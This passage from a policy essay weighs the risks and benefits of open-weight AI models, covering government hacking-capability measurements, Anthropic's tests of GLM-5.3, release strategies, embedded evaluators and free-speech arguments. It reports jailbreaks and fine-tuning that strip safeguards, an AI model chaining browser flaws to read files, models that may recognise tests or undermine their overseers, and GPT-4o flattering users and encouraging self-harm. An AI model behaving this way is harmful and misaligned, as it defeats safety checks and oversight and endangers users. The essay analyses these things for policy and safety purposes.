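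The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A technically minded beginner could do 18 of them, while eight required an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models released four months before it.

For the other, longer test, the institute built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and gave each model ten tries at a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there would not guarantee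 success against a well-run company.

AISI concluded that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Other groups have reached similar figures. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

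| Measured by | Open model | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's own hacking tests | 4 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Vonk | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking measure | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

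These numbers are averages over many tasks, and a model can be much further behind on an important one. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months. In July, British and American government testers tried another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, on 41 tasks that involved attacking known software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which was the most severe outcome. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

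AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 within weeks.

### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and given it only to selected defenders. In their September report on GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues examined whether the open model had the same ability.

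They gave both models known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and counted the attacks that worked from start to finish. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. In a harder test of 100 tasks taken from open source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. These success rates are low, but an attacker can run a model many times and needs only one attack to work.

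An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that could exploit them together to read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

The researchers ran these tests in isolated environments, so they measured ability, not damage. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. On CAISI's version of the browser test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%, a wider gap than Anthropic found. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Both CAISI and Anthropic tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. Irregular, which does not sell a rival model, reported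 in October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

So evidence from outside Anthropic also supports the finding about capability, but Anthropic's judgement of the danger is less secure. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", and Vonk notes that they do not mention Z.ai's two-week delay to strengthen its safeguards. He thinks both accounts can be true, since people could remove whatever Z.ai added in those two weeks. The lack of publicly known attacks, which Lambert pointed out, is still some evidence against Anthropic's judgement.

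### Marginal risk

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published the most influential criticism of the case for withholding weights, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They accept that developers lose control of open models, and Zhang reports that they list the developer's inability to withdraw a model or monitor its use among the features that set open models apart. But they object to counting every harm that an open model could do as a harm that its release would cause. They argue for measuring marginal risk instead, meaning the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, existing open models, search engines and other tools.

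Their framework has six steps. A researcher should:

1. identify the threat, including who would attack and how;
2. estimate how large the risk is without open models;
3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. produce evidence of what open models add;
5. ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition;
6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

The risk an open model adds is what remains after accounting for the other means criminals have and the defenses already in place. For example, an open model can write thousands of fraudulent emails, but criminals could already write their own or give a closed chatbot a false reason for requesting them, and email providers filter messages whoever wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some steps in this assessment. They judged the research on cyberattacks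 and biological weapons insufficient to show how much risk open models added.

This complaint was fair in 2024, but it is harder to make about hacking now because the tests of GLM-5.3 compare it directly with other models. How much ability GLM-5.3 adds depends on the model it is compared with. It adds a new ability compared with GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model, which never took full control of a program in Anthropic's harder test. It adds almost none compared with Mythos Preview, but that model was available only to vetted users, so a criminal could not get it. Anthropic also reports that the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

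The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on which more than 100 independent experts and 30 countries worked, warns that marginal-risk comparisons need a shared baseline that is often hard to establish, according to Zhang. Tse and colleagues cite the report's view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

The test has a more serious weakness when developers apply it repeatedly. Suppose each new open model makes a successful attack 5% more likely. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases a successful attack is 63% more likely. The baseline also moves with each release. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, the next open model with the same hacking ability adds hardly any risk, and its developer could pass the test without any safeguards. OpenAI's gpt-oss had a similar advantage in 2025 because other open models already matched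 it on biology.

Marginal risk is still a reasonable test for a single release decision, because withholding a model that adds no risk beyond that of existing models gives up its benefits without preventing harm. But somebody also has to track the total risk, for instance by comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date, and individual developers have little reason to do that.

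### What a delay of four to seven months gains

If an equally capable open model will appear soon anyway, withholding a model only gives defenders more time. How much that helps depends on how they use it.

Suppose a company develops a closed model that can exploit a flaw in 600 of a hospital group's computers, and the group can repair 100 computers a month. If the company publishes the weights on the first day, attackers can target 600 vulnerable computers in the first month, 500 in the second and so on, for a total of 2,100 computer-months of exposure. If the company withholds the weights but warns the hospital group, and an equally capable open model appears four months later, only 200 computers are still vulnerable by then. Total exposure is then 300 computer-months, 86% less. If the open model appears after seven months, the group has already repaired every computer.

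The benefit is smaller if repairs are slow. If the hospital repairs 25 computers a month, the job takes two years, and the same gaps remove 30% and 49% of the exposure. If nobody tells the hospital about the flaw, it repairs nothing, and withholding the model only delays the full 2,100 computer-months of exposure.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before Z.ai published a model of similar ability at the end of August. This gave defenders a head start of four to five months. AISI also describes the gap as time to prepare.

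Biological defences take longer because a country may need years to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. Four months would help little with that work, though four months without an attack would still be valuable.

The four-to-seven-month figure applies only to a company that is ahead of every open developer. Z.ai is an open developer, so the gain from withholding GLM-5.3 would have lasted until another open developer caught up, and nobody has measured how long that takes. Kimi K3's failure on all 41 exploit tasks in July suggests that at least one competitor was not close to catching up. The four-to-seven-month gap also exists partly because the leading companies keep their weights closed, and it would disappear if they published their best models on completion.

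### From testing to bans

Most of the measures safety researchers discuss would let developers publish most models, though critics often treat proposals to limit release as demands for a ban.

Pre-release testing is the mildest measure, since it only commits the developer to finding out what a model can do. With an open model, testers have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and measure what the model can do without them. Zhang argues that testers should also write down in advance which attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Otherwise, one company may report that its model gives little help to trained scientists and another that its model gives a lot of help to beginners, and nobody can compare the two results.

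Even well-designed tests have limits. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Mila institute in Montreal, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic said that after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

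Since a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many large developers have published policies that set capability thresholds. The developers promise to add specified protections to a model, or withhold it, if tests show that it can do a specified dangerous thing. Nearly all of these policies cover hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang cites a warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the policies remain largely untested and might not hold under pressure.

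Tse and colleagues adapt the method to open models. They use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings, and estimate risk from where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope. Because a developer can't intervene after release, they want an open model to trigger concern at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Their guidelines cover only models near the frontier in some dangerous field, to avoid burdening the developers of smaller ones. Z.ai helped write the guidelines, which makes them more interesting but also harder to take at face value, given what others found in GLM-5.3.

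Staged release, which OpenAI tried with GPT-2, postpones publication while evidence of a model's safety accumulates. MIT Technology Review reports that many experts favour it. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the journalists Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify a delay on safety grounds. A two-week delay gives enough time to run tests but not for defenders to repair much software, and releasing the weights afterwards is just as irreversible.

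Structured access lets chosen people use or study a model while the developer keeps the weights. Project Glasswing worked this way. Axios reports that Z.ai also gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and said it would restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Such a restriction binds only people who use Z.ai's own service, since anyone with the weights can ignore it. The weakness of structured access is that the developer picks the users. It may never choose a small charity or a university in a poorer country, and it may prefer not to invite its critics.

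A ban could forbid developers to publish certain weights, or forbid people to use them. In July 2026, some American officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese models. A ban on use would do little about misuse, because criminals would keep using copies they already had.

### Amodei's position in July 2026

Amodei responded to that idea in a post on open weights, dated 27 July, on Anthropic's website. In it, he denied that the company had ever sought a ban. Many technology companies had just signed a letter defending open models, and Anthropic was the most prominent one that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

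His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or for severe repression of its own people. He considers open weights irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the army. His lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open models from any country may pose more of this second kind of risk than closed ones, because developers find it very hard to restrict or monitor them and can't withdraw them.

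Amodei supports three measures:

1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. He expects this to slow Chinese military AI and, indirectly, the training of dangerous models beyond the reach of American law.
2. Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers get more from the chips they have.
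3. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He wants the tests to apply worldwide, which would require China's cooperation, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. He also mentions research on safer ways to train open models, some of it by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

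Amodei agrees with the industry letter that open models widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He rejects its claims that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where he fears that an attacker could move quickly with widely available materials while defenders would need years.

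His denial is consistent with the measures he lists, none of which bans open models as a category. But he does not say in the post what should happen to a model that fails the tests. If developers could not publish a model that failed, mandatory testing would in effect ban the most capable open models whenever their developers could not make the safeguards hold. A closed model with the same abilities might pass, because its developer can still monitor users. Limits on chips and distillation would also hold back several of Anthropic's competitors. That doesn't make his arguments wrong, and much of the evidence for them comes from governments and independent testers.

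### Where other safety researchers stand

Tse and colleagues are more favourable to openness than Amodei. They begin their guidelines with its benefits, including safety research that requires direct access to weights, and want special caution only for models near the frontier. AISI lists similar benefits, and its researchers use open weights for some of their safety work. Ending open release entirely would therefore also hinder some safety research.

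Henry Papadatos, who heads the risk-management organisation SaferAI, says companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He was answering Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, opposes publishing the weights of any large model and has compared it to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop.

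Much of this disagreement is about whether developers must prove a model safe before publishing it. Amodei wants tests to decide whether an open model is too dangerous, so a developer could publish any model that tests did not show to be harmful. If Krueger is right that tests cannot establish safety, a developer who had to prove a frontier model safe first could never publish it.

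## How do open-source groups and libraries defend open weights?

Defenders of open weights seldom deny that a release is permanent. The Open Source Initiative agrees that developers should release models more mindfully, even in *Openness Made All of This Possible*, its July 2026 protest against possible American restrictions on Chinese open models. The dispute is over what people lose when only the developer has the weights. Open-source groups say that outsiders can no longer check a model properly, that defenders get worse tools, that a few companies gain too much power, and that governments gain a way to restrict speech. Librarians add that they would have to send their readers' questions to a vendor.

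### What outsiders can learn only from the weights

Anyone can type questions into a closed model and study the answers. Someone who has the weights can also record the numbers inside the model while it produces an answer, change some of them and see how the answer changes. Researchers call this work interpretability, and it may eventually show whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave differently outside them.

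*The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for CSET by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), examined what researchers do with weights. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 whose work required the weights. They also reviewed 137 papers that used closed models, in which researchers did little except write prompts and study the replies.

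| Use | What the researchers did | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trained the model further for a task | 67% | Only in limited ways |
| Examination | Studied the model's internal workings | 27% | Only in limited ways |
| Compression | Made the model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% | No |
| Modification | Altered the model in other ways | 16% | No |
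| Continued pretraining | Added general knowledge from large datasets | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merged models, or joined text and image models | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Compared computer chips | 1% | No |

Some of these papers directly concern safety. In one, researchers edited single layers of a model and found that even a minor edit could produce badly behaved answers about biotechnology and finance. In another, researchers made images that controlled the output of a model that reads images, with a success rate above 80%. One type of image overrode the model's safety training, and another extracted information from the conversation. Without the weights, testers have to guess how each pixel affects the answer instead of calculating it.

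Miller and colleagues selected papers that needed model weights, so their percentages do not show how much research would stop without access to weights. Most of the models they covered have between 7 and 70 billion weights, and 49 of the 258 papers used GPT-2. A rule that banned publishing only the most dangerous models would not have affected this work.

But small models may not behave like large ones, which is the best scientific reason for publishing larger models too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a near-frontier model. The paper's 22 authors include people from Hugging Face, AISI and the Center for AI Safety. They describe 16 unsolved problems in filtering training data, making models resist tampering,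 testing models after tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them after release.

Outsiders have already made progress on the tampering tests. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study from August 2026 in which researchers built a standard set of attacks, called TamperBench, and got past the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tried it on. Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the Waterloo laboratory that led the work with the non-profit FAR.AI, found the results sobering but still called open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability". The study is a slightly circular example of their value to research, since the weakness matters most in models that people can download. But companies that let customers fine-tune a closed model can also learn from the tests, because they face a version of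 the same problem.

Weights alone do not reveal much about how a model acquired a bias or a dangerous skill. Finding out requires the training data, which none of the eight model families in the CSET study included. Casper and colleagues report that experiments on filtering dangerous texts out of training data have had mixed results, which are hard to compare because developers often don't say how much they filtered. They want developers to be open about methods and safety tests as well as weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* gives an example of weights released without such openness about safety: within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without presenting comparable safety evaluations.

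### Could embedded evaluators do the same work?

A developer can also give outsiders access without releasing the weights. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out the reasons, though Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was hoping to do such work itself. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using it internally for months, and a model that pursued its own aims could have interfered with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. A public download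 also contains only the finished model, so it would not reveal what happened during internal use or what procedures the company follows. Apollo also worries that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Access to the weights does help with this problem, because researchers can look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test.

Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work inside Anthropic by mid-October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require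 METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it printed a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly.

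OpenAI has narrower arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. It negotiated the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors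 but agreed that the access fell short of the pledge.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can end its access at will. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor in that position.

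Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Open weights help most with repeatability. Anthropic and CAISI got different results when they gave GLM-5.3 similar browser tests, and anyone with enough hardware can download the model and find out why. Nobody outside Anthropic can investigate METR's findings this way. The Open Source Initiative says that banning Chinese models in the United States would stop Americans from examining them while everyone else went on using them.

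Embedded evaluators with proper access are better than downloadable weights for judging whether a company is behaving responsibly. But they are a poor substitute for open science, because six people chosen by agreement with the company cannot try as wide a range of ideas as hundreds of research groups can. Miller and colleagues note that developers could give researchers much deeper access over the internet without releasing weights, but have commercial reasons not to.

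### Do many eyes make a model safer?

In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a June 2026 op-ed, Xu and Nathan Lambert argue that open models are mostly safer because more engineers can remove unwanted behaviour, such as censorship, and fix bugs in the software that runs them. They apply to open models a saying from the early days of Linux, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

The saying describes how volunteers repair ordinary programs. Someone reads the source code of a web server, finds the line that lets intruders in and proposes a fix. The maintainers check it and publish a new version, and the people who run the server install it because the flaw puts them at risk.

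Model weights, unlike software code, contain no faulty line to find. Developers can train a model to stop giving dangerous answers, but they cannot confirm that the behaviour has gone by inspecting the new weights. The larger difference is that the people misusing the model would have to install the fix. Suppose volunteers discover that an open model writes convincing messages for defrauding pensioners, and they publish a version that refuses. A bank's customer service department will switch to it, but a fraudster will keep the old version because he wants the model to write those messages.

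A developer can withdraw a closed model more easily than one with open weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. The testers did not need GPT-4o's weights to find its problems, so outsiders can find at least some serious flaws in a closed model.

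The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many subjects, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can block a jailbreak once they know about it. For open models, the French company Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images for harmful content. It will help a school that wants a safe chatbot, but a criminal can leave it switched off.

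The comparison with open source software holds for the programs that run a model and for faults that its users want to fix, but not for misuse, which is what safety researchers worry about.

Xu and Lambert's case also rests on defenders' need for AI to find flaws in systems other than the models themselves, and open-source groups have a stronger argument here. EFF cites an open letter from security experts who objected when the US government restricted Anthropic's best models in 2026. They argued that the restrictions kept developers from finding and fixing vulnerabilities before adversaries with nearly equal AI could exploit them. Those models were closed, so the letter supports wide access, which a company can provide without releasing the weights. Open weights matter more to defenders whom no company would select for access, who are not allowed to send their code to an outside firm, or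 who cannot pay.

Cost is an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A volunteer who maintains a free program could therefore run about 70 long sessions with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's, though DeepSeek's model also got less far into the network. Attackers get the same discount, and whether they or the maintainers gain more depends mainly on how fast people install fixes, which open weights don't speed up.

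### The claim that research found no evidence

The Open Source Initiative goes further in its July 2026 statement, writing that the research cited in its advice to the White House found "no evidence" that people can misuse open-weight models more easily than closed ones.

That advice came in a March 2025 letter, printed in the Open Source Initiative's *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* (2025). The letter addresses the risks of open-weight models in one sentence, at the end of a paragraph on why open source code is secure. According to that sentence, researchers had found no evidence that open-weight models face greater risks from hacking or misuse than closed software does. It doesn't name the researchers or cite a study.

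The sentence had some basis when the Initiative wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that research was insufficient to show how much risk open models added in hacking and biology. But they had not compared open and closed models and found them equally safe.

There was already evidence of some kinds of misuse. Casper and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, write that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite experiments from 2023 onwards in which fine-tuning undid language models' safeguards.

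By July 2026 the claim was out of date. Casper and colleagues had reported in March that people had fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that testers could get past the refusal by trying a few more times. The Waterloo study and Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 followed within two months.

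The Initiative could have defended a narrower claim about harm, since a model can be easy to misuse even if nobody has done great damage with it. Lambert's point that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 was still true in early October. That is a reason to doubt the worst predictions, but it does not make open weights as hard to misuse as a monitored service.

### Concentration of power, and a proposal to publish everything

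Xu and Lambert describe OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly, with open models as the only counterweight. They complain that Anthropic made its most advanced model less capable when customers used it to improve someone else's model. A company that sells access can do that, and its customers may have no comparable alternative. The Open Source Initiative fears that restrictions would push start-ups towards a handful of closed services whose owners set the prices and lobby for the restrictions. An industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asks for wider access, more competition and more user control, all of which would help Nvidia sell chips.

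Some institutions already rely on this counterweight. The AI Lab of the City University of New York uses open-weight models for nearly all its applications. The lab's *running on open weights* gives two reasons: the models cost a fraction of what the leading closed models cost, and the lab does not have to depend on any single company.

Safety researchers who share the worry about power can still doubt that publishing weights solves the problem. People who download a model can use it, but they don't gain the computing power to train its successor, so they depend on companies like Alibaba or Z.ai to keep publishing. A government or company that wanted to dominate others could also keep its best model secret. Open weights do prevent a subtler kind of control, because the developer cannot raise the price of a downloaded copy, change its behaviour or take it away.

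Jake Gold, a software engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, wants to use openness to slow the whole AI race. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) replied in September to Amodei's call for developers to slow down together. He proposes a law requiring companies that offer an AI model to the public to publish its weights. Anthropic would have had to publish the weights of Fable the day it released the model. Internal and research models would be exempt.

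Gold thinks every form of regulation except his proposed law ends in capture, meaning it comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that governments need the leading laboratories' help to write technical rules, that each incident leads to another rule, and that only large companies can afford the lawyers to keep up. His law is short and would cost those companies a great deal.

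He does not explain in detail how it would slow them down, but a simple example shows how it could. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and sells 500 million units of use at $5 each, each of which costs $2 in computing. It earns $1.5 billion above its running costs, which pays for the training and leaves $500 million. If it has to publish the weights, other firms can offer the same model for, say, $2.50. If the company matches that price, it earns only $250 million above its running costs, a quarter of what it spent on training. Even if the lower price doubled its sales, it would recover only half. Investors would presumably pay for fewer and cheaper training runs.

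The same law would help everyone else go faster. A rival that downloads the model saves the $1 billion and can spend its money on improving the model. More companies would then be close to the front, and Bostrom thought developers were most likely to skimp on safety in that situation. The Open Source Initiative boasts that a technique published in Beijing is refined in Boston and put to use in Bangalore within weeks. If that is right, openness speeds up progress, and people who want to slow AI down should not count on openness to do it. Chinese companies have also kept training better models while publishing their weights, and AISI found that they were closing the gap.

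The exemption is the proposal's other weakness. A company could keep its best model for its own staff, use it to design the next one and offer the public something weaker, although Gold writes that there is nothing in his law to dodge. It could also sell access to selected businesses and argue that they are not the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen defenders for months. A law that made release more expensive would encourage more of this, and outsiders would know less about the most capable models than they do now.

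Nobody has tried such a law, so its net effect on speed is a guess. Its effect on misuse is more predictable. Defenders would lose the months they now have between the release of a closed model and the release of an open equivalent, unless the developer withheld the model.

### Are weights speech?

EFF's argument rests on free speech and does not depend on openness being safe. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic shut the models down to comply. EFF replied that code is still speech, as it had argued in the encryption cases of the 1990s.

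EFF bases its reasoning on the earlier court decisions, which held that the First Amendment protects people who publish software because code conveys ideas and technical knowledge as well as doing a job. It argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns, because activists and ordinary users need these tools to express themselves. It adds that governments can easily abuse export controls that lack clear standards. In this case, it suspects that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models to kill people autonomously or to spy on Americans.

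EFF does not claim that all regulation is unconstitutional, and accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited rules if these are rational and treat companies alike. The evidence supports its point about equal treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown a large jump in hacking ability in April, as Mythos Preview had, yet EFF notes that the government left other models with similar abilities to a voluntary testing scheme. EFF was less persuasive when it said that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was hardly new for a language model, because it was the size of those jumps that alarmed the testers. Its prediction that others were closing the gap came true about two months later with GLM-5.3.

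Mythos and Fable are closed models, so the June dispute was about who may use a company's service. Whether a developer has a constitutional right to publish weights is a separate question that depends on how closely weights resemble the code in the encryption cases.

Daniel Bernstein wrote his encryption program himself and wanted other mathematicians to read it and discuss the method. In 1996, the judge saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. Model weights, however, are calculated by a computer, and no one, including the developer, can read an idea in them directly. In this respect they are closer to a compiled program, the ones and zeros that a computer produces from source code so that the program can run.

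The Open Source Initiative's definition, which asks for code and data information as well as weights, supports the same conclusion. The training code most resembles Bernstein's program, and safety researchers have said much less about restricting it. People who think nobody can own weights, because they doubt that weights have a human author, will also find it harder to describe them as their developer's expression, although the legal tests for copyright and free speech are different.

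The comparison still has some merit, because researchers do learn from one another's weights, as the 258 papers in the CSET study show. A scientist who publishes a fine-tuned model is also communicating a result that others can check. A court could protect that exchange without deciding that each number in a model is speech.

Treating weights as protected speech would not settle whether a government could restrict them. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A government that restricted weights because they help people break into computers would make the same argument. It would have to show that the danger was real and that the rule did not burden much more speech than necessary,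 and a ban on all open models could hardly meet that standard.

The facts also made encryption easier to defend than open weights. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, and the government objected that these included criminals and foreign powers. A model that can write working exploits gives its user a way to attack others. Digital rights lawyers were right about encryption partly because it turned out to be safe to publish, and each capable model needs its own evidence on whether it is safe to publish.

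### Local models in libraries

Libraries have more modest uses in mind. The August 2026 guide that Ontario's university libraries (OCUL) produced with Choice, an American publisher for academic librarians, concentrates on tasks such as analysing documents and writing metadata (the titles, dates and subject headings people use to find things in a catalogue). Downes quotes its statement that free programs such as LM Studio and Ollama have made it much easier to run a model on one's own computer.

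Privacy is the main attraction of open weights. A library might inherit 5,000 letters from a local doctor, many about named patients. An archivist could use an open model on her own machine to draft a description of each letter for her to check, without any letter leaving the building. With a commercial chatbot, she would first have to find out what the company stores, for how long and in which country, and then trust it to keep its word.

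The British charity mySociety has done something similar with survey answers from users of WriteToThem, its website for contacting politicians. It asks people to leave out personal details, but enough include them that it treats all the answers as private. According to mySociety's *Running open LLM models* (2025), it ran a version of OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights on a laptop to write readable descriptions of groups of similar answers. It also tried the model on Hugging Face's computers, but kept the sensitive data on its own.

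Running an open model on a library's own computer keeps readers' questions from outside companies, but the computer may still record every question. Staff or a court could read those records, so librarians have to turn off record-keeping or delete the records, as many already do with borrowing histories. Running an open model on a rented server protects privacy less, because the questions go to another company.

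Preservation gives libraries a reason to want the weights themselves. Companies retire old versions of closed models, and Miller and colleagues point out that nobody can then repeat research that used them. A historian who used a model in 2026 to sort a century of newspaper articles by subject may face questions about her method in 2040. She can only describe what she did if the model was closed, but a library can store the exact version of an open model with the software that runs it. An institution that keeps digitised newspapers can easily store a 28-gigabyte file. Patrick Masson, who directs the Apereo Foundation, argues in its *Apereo Endorses OSI's Response to U.S. AI Action Plan* that open source AI makes research reproducible and algorithms testable. This requires more than weights, since a library that stores Qwen3 still cannot show anyone what Alibaba trained it on.

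A stored copy also makes the library less dependent on vendors. Librarians have long dealt with journal publishers who raise prices every year on material their readers need. A model on the library's own computer will cost the same to run next year and behave the same way. However, staff have to maintain it, and there may be no supplier to call if it has a serious fault.

Safety researchers have little reason to object to any of this while the models are so small, though a law could still hurt libraries if it made developers of small models pay for tests designed for large ones. But small models are improving. If a model that fits on an archivist's laptop one day has the hacking ability that GLM-5.3 has now, librarians and safety researchers will disagree about whether its weights should be open.

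## What have governments done about open models, and who lobbied them?

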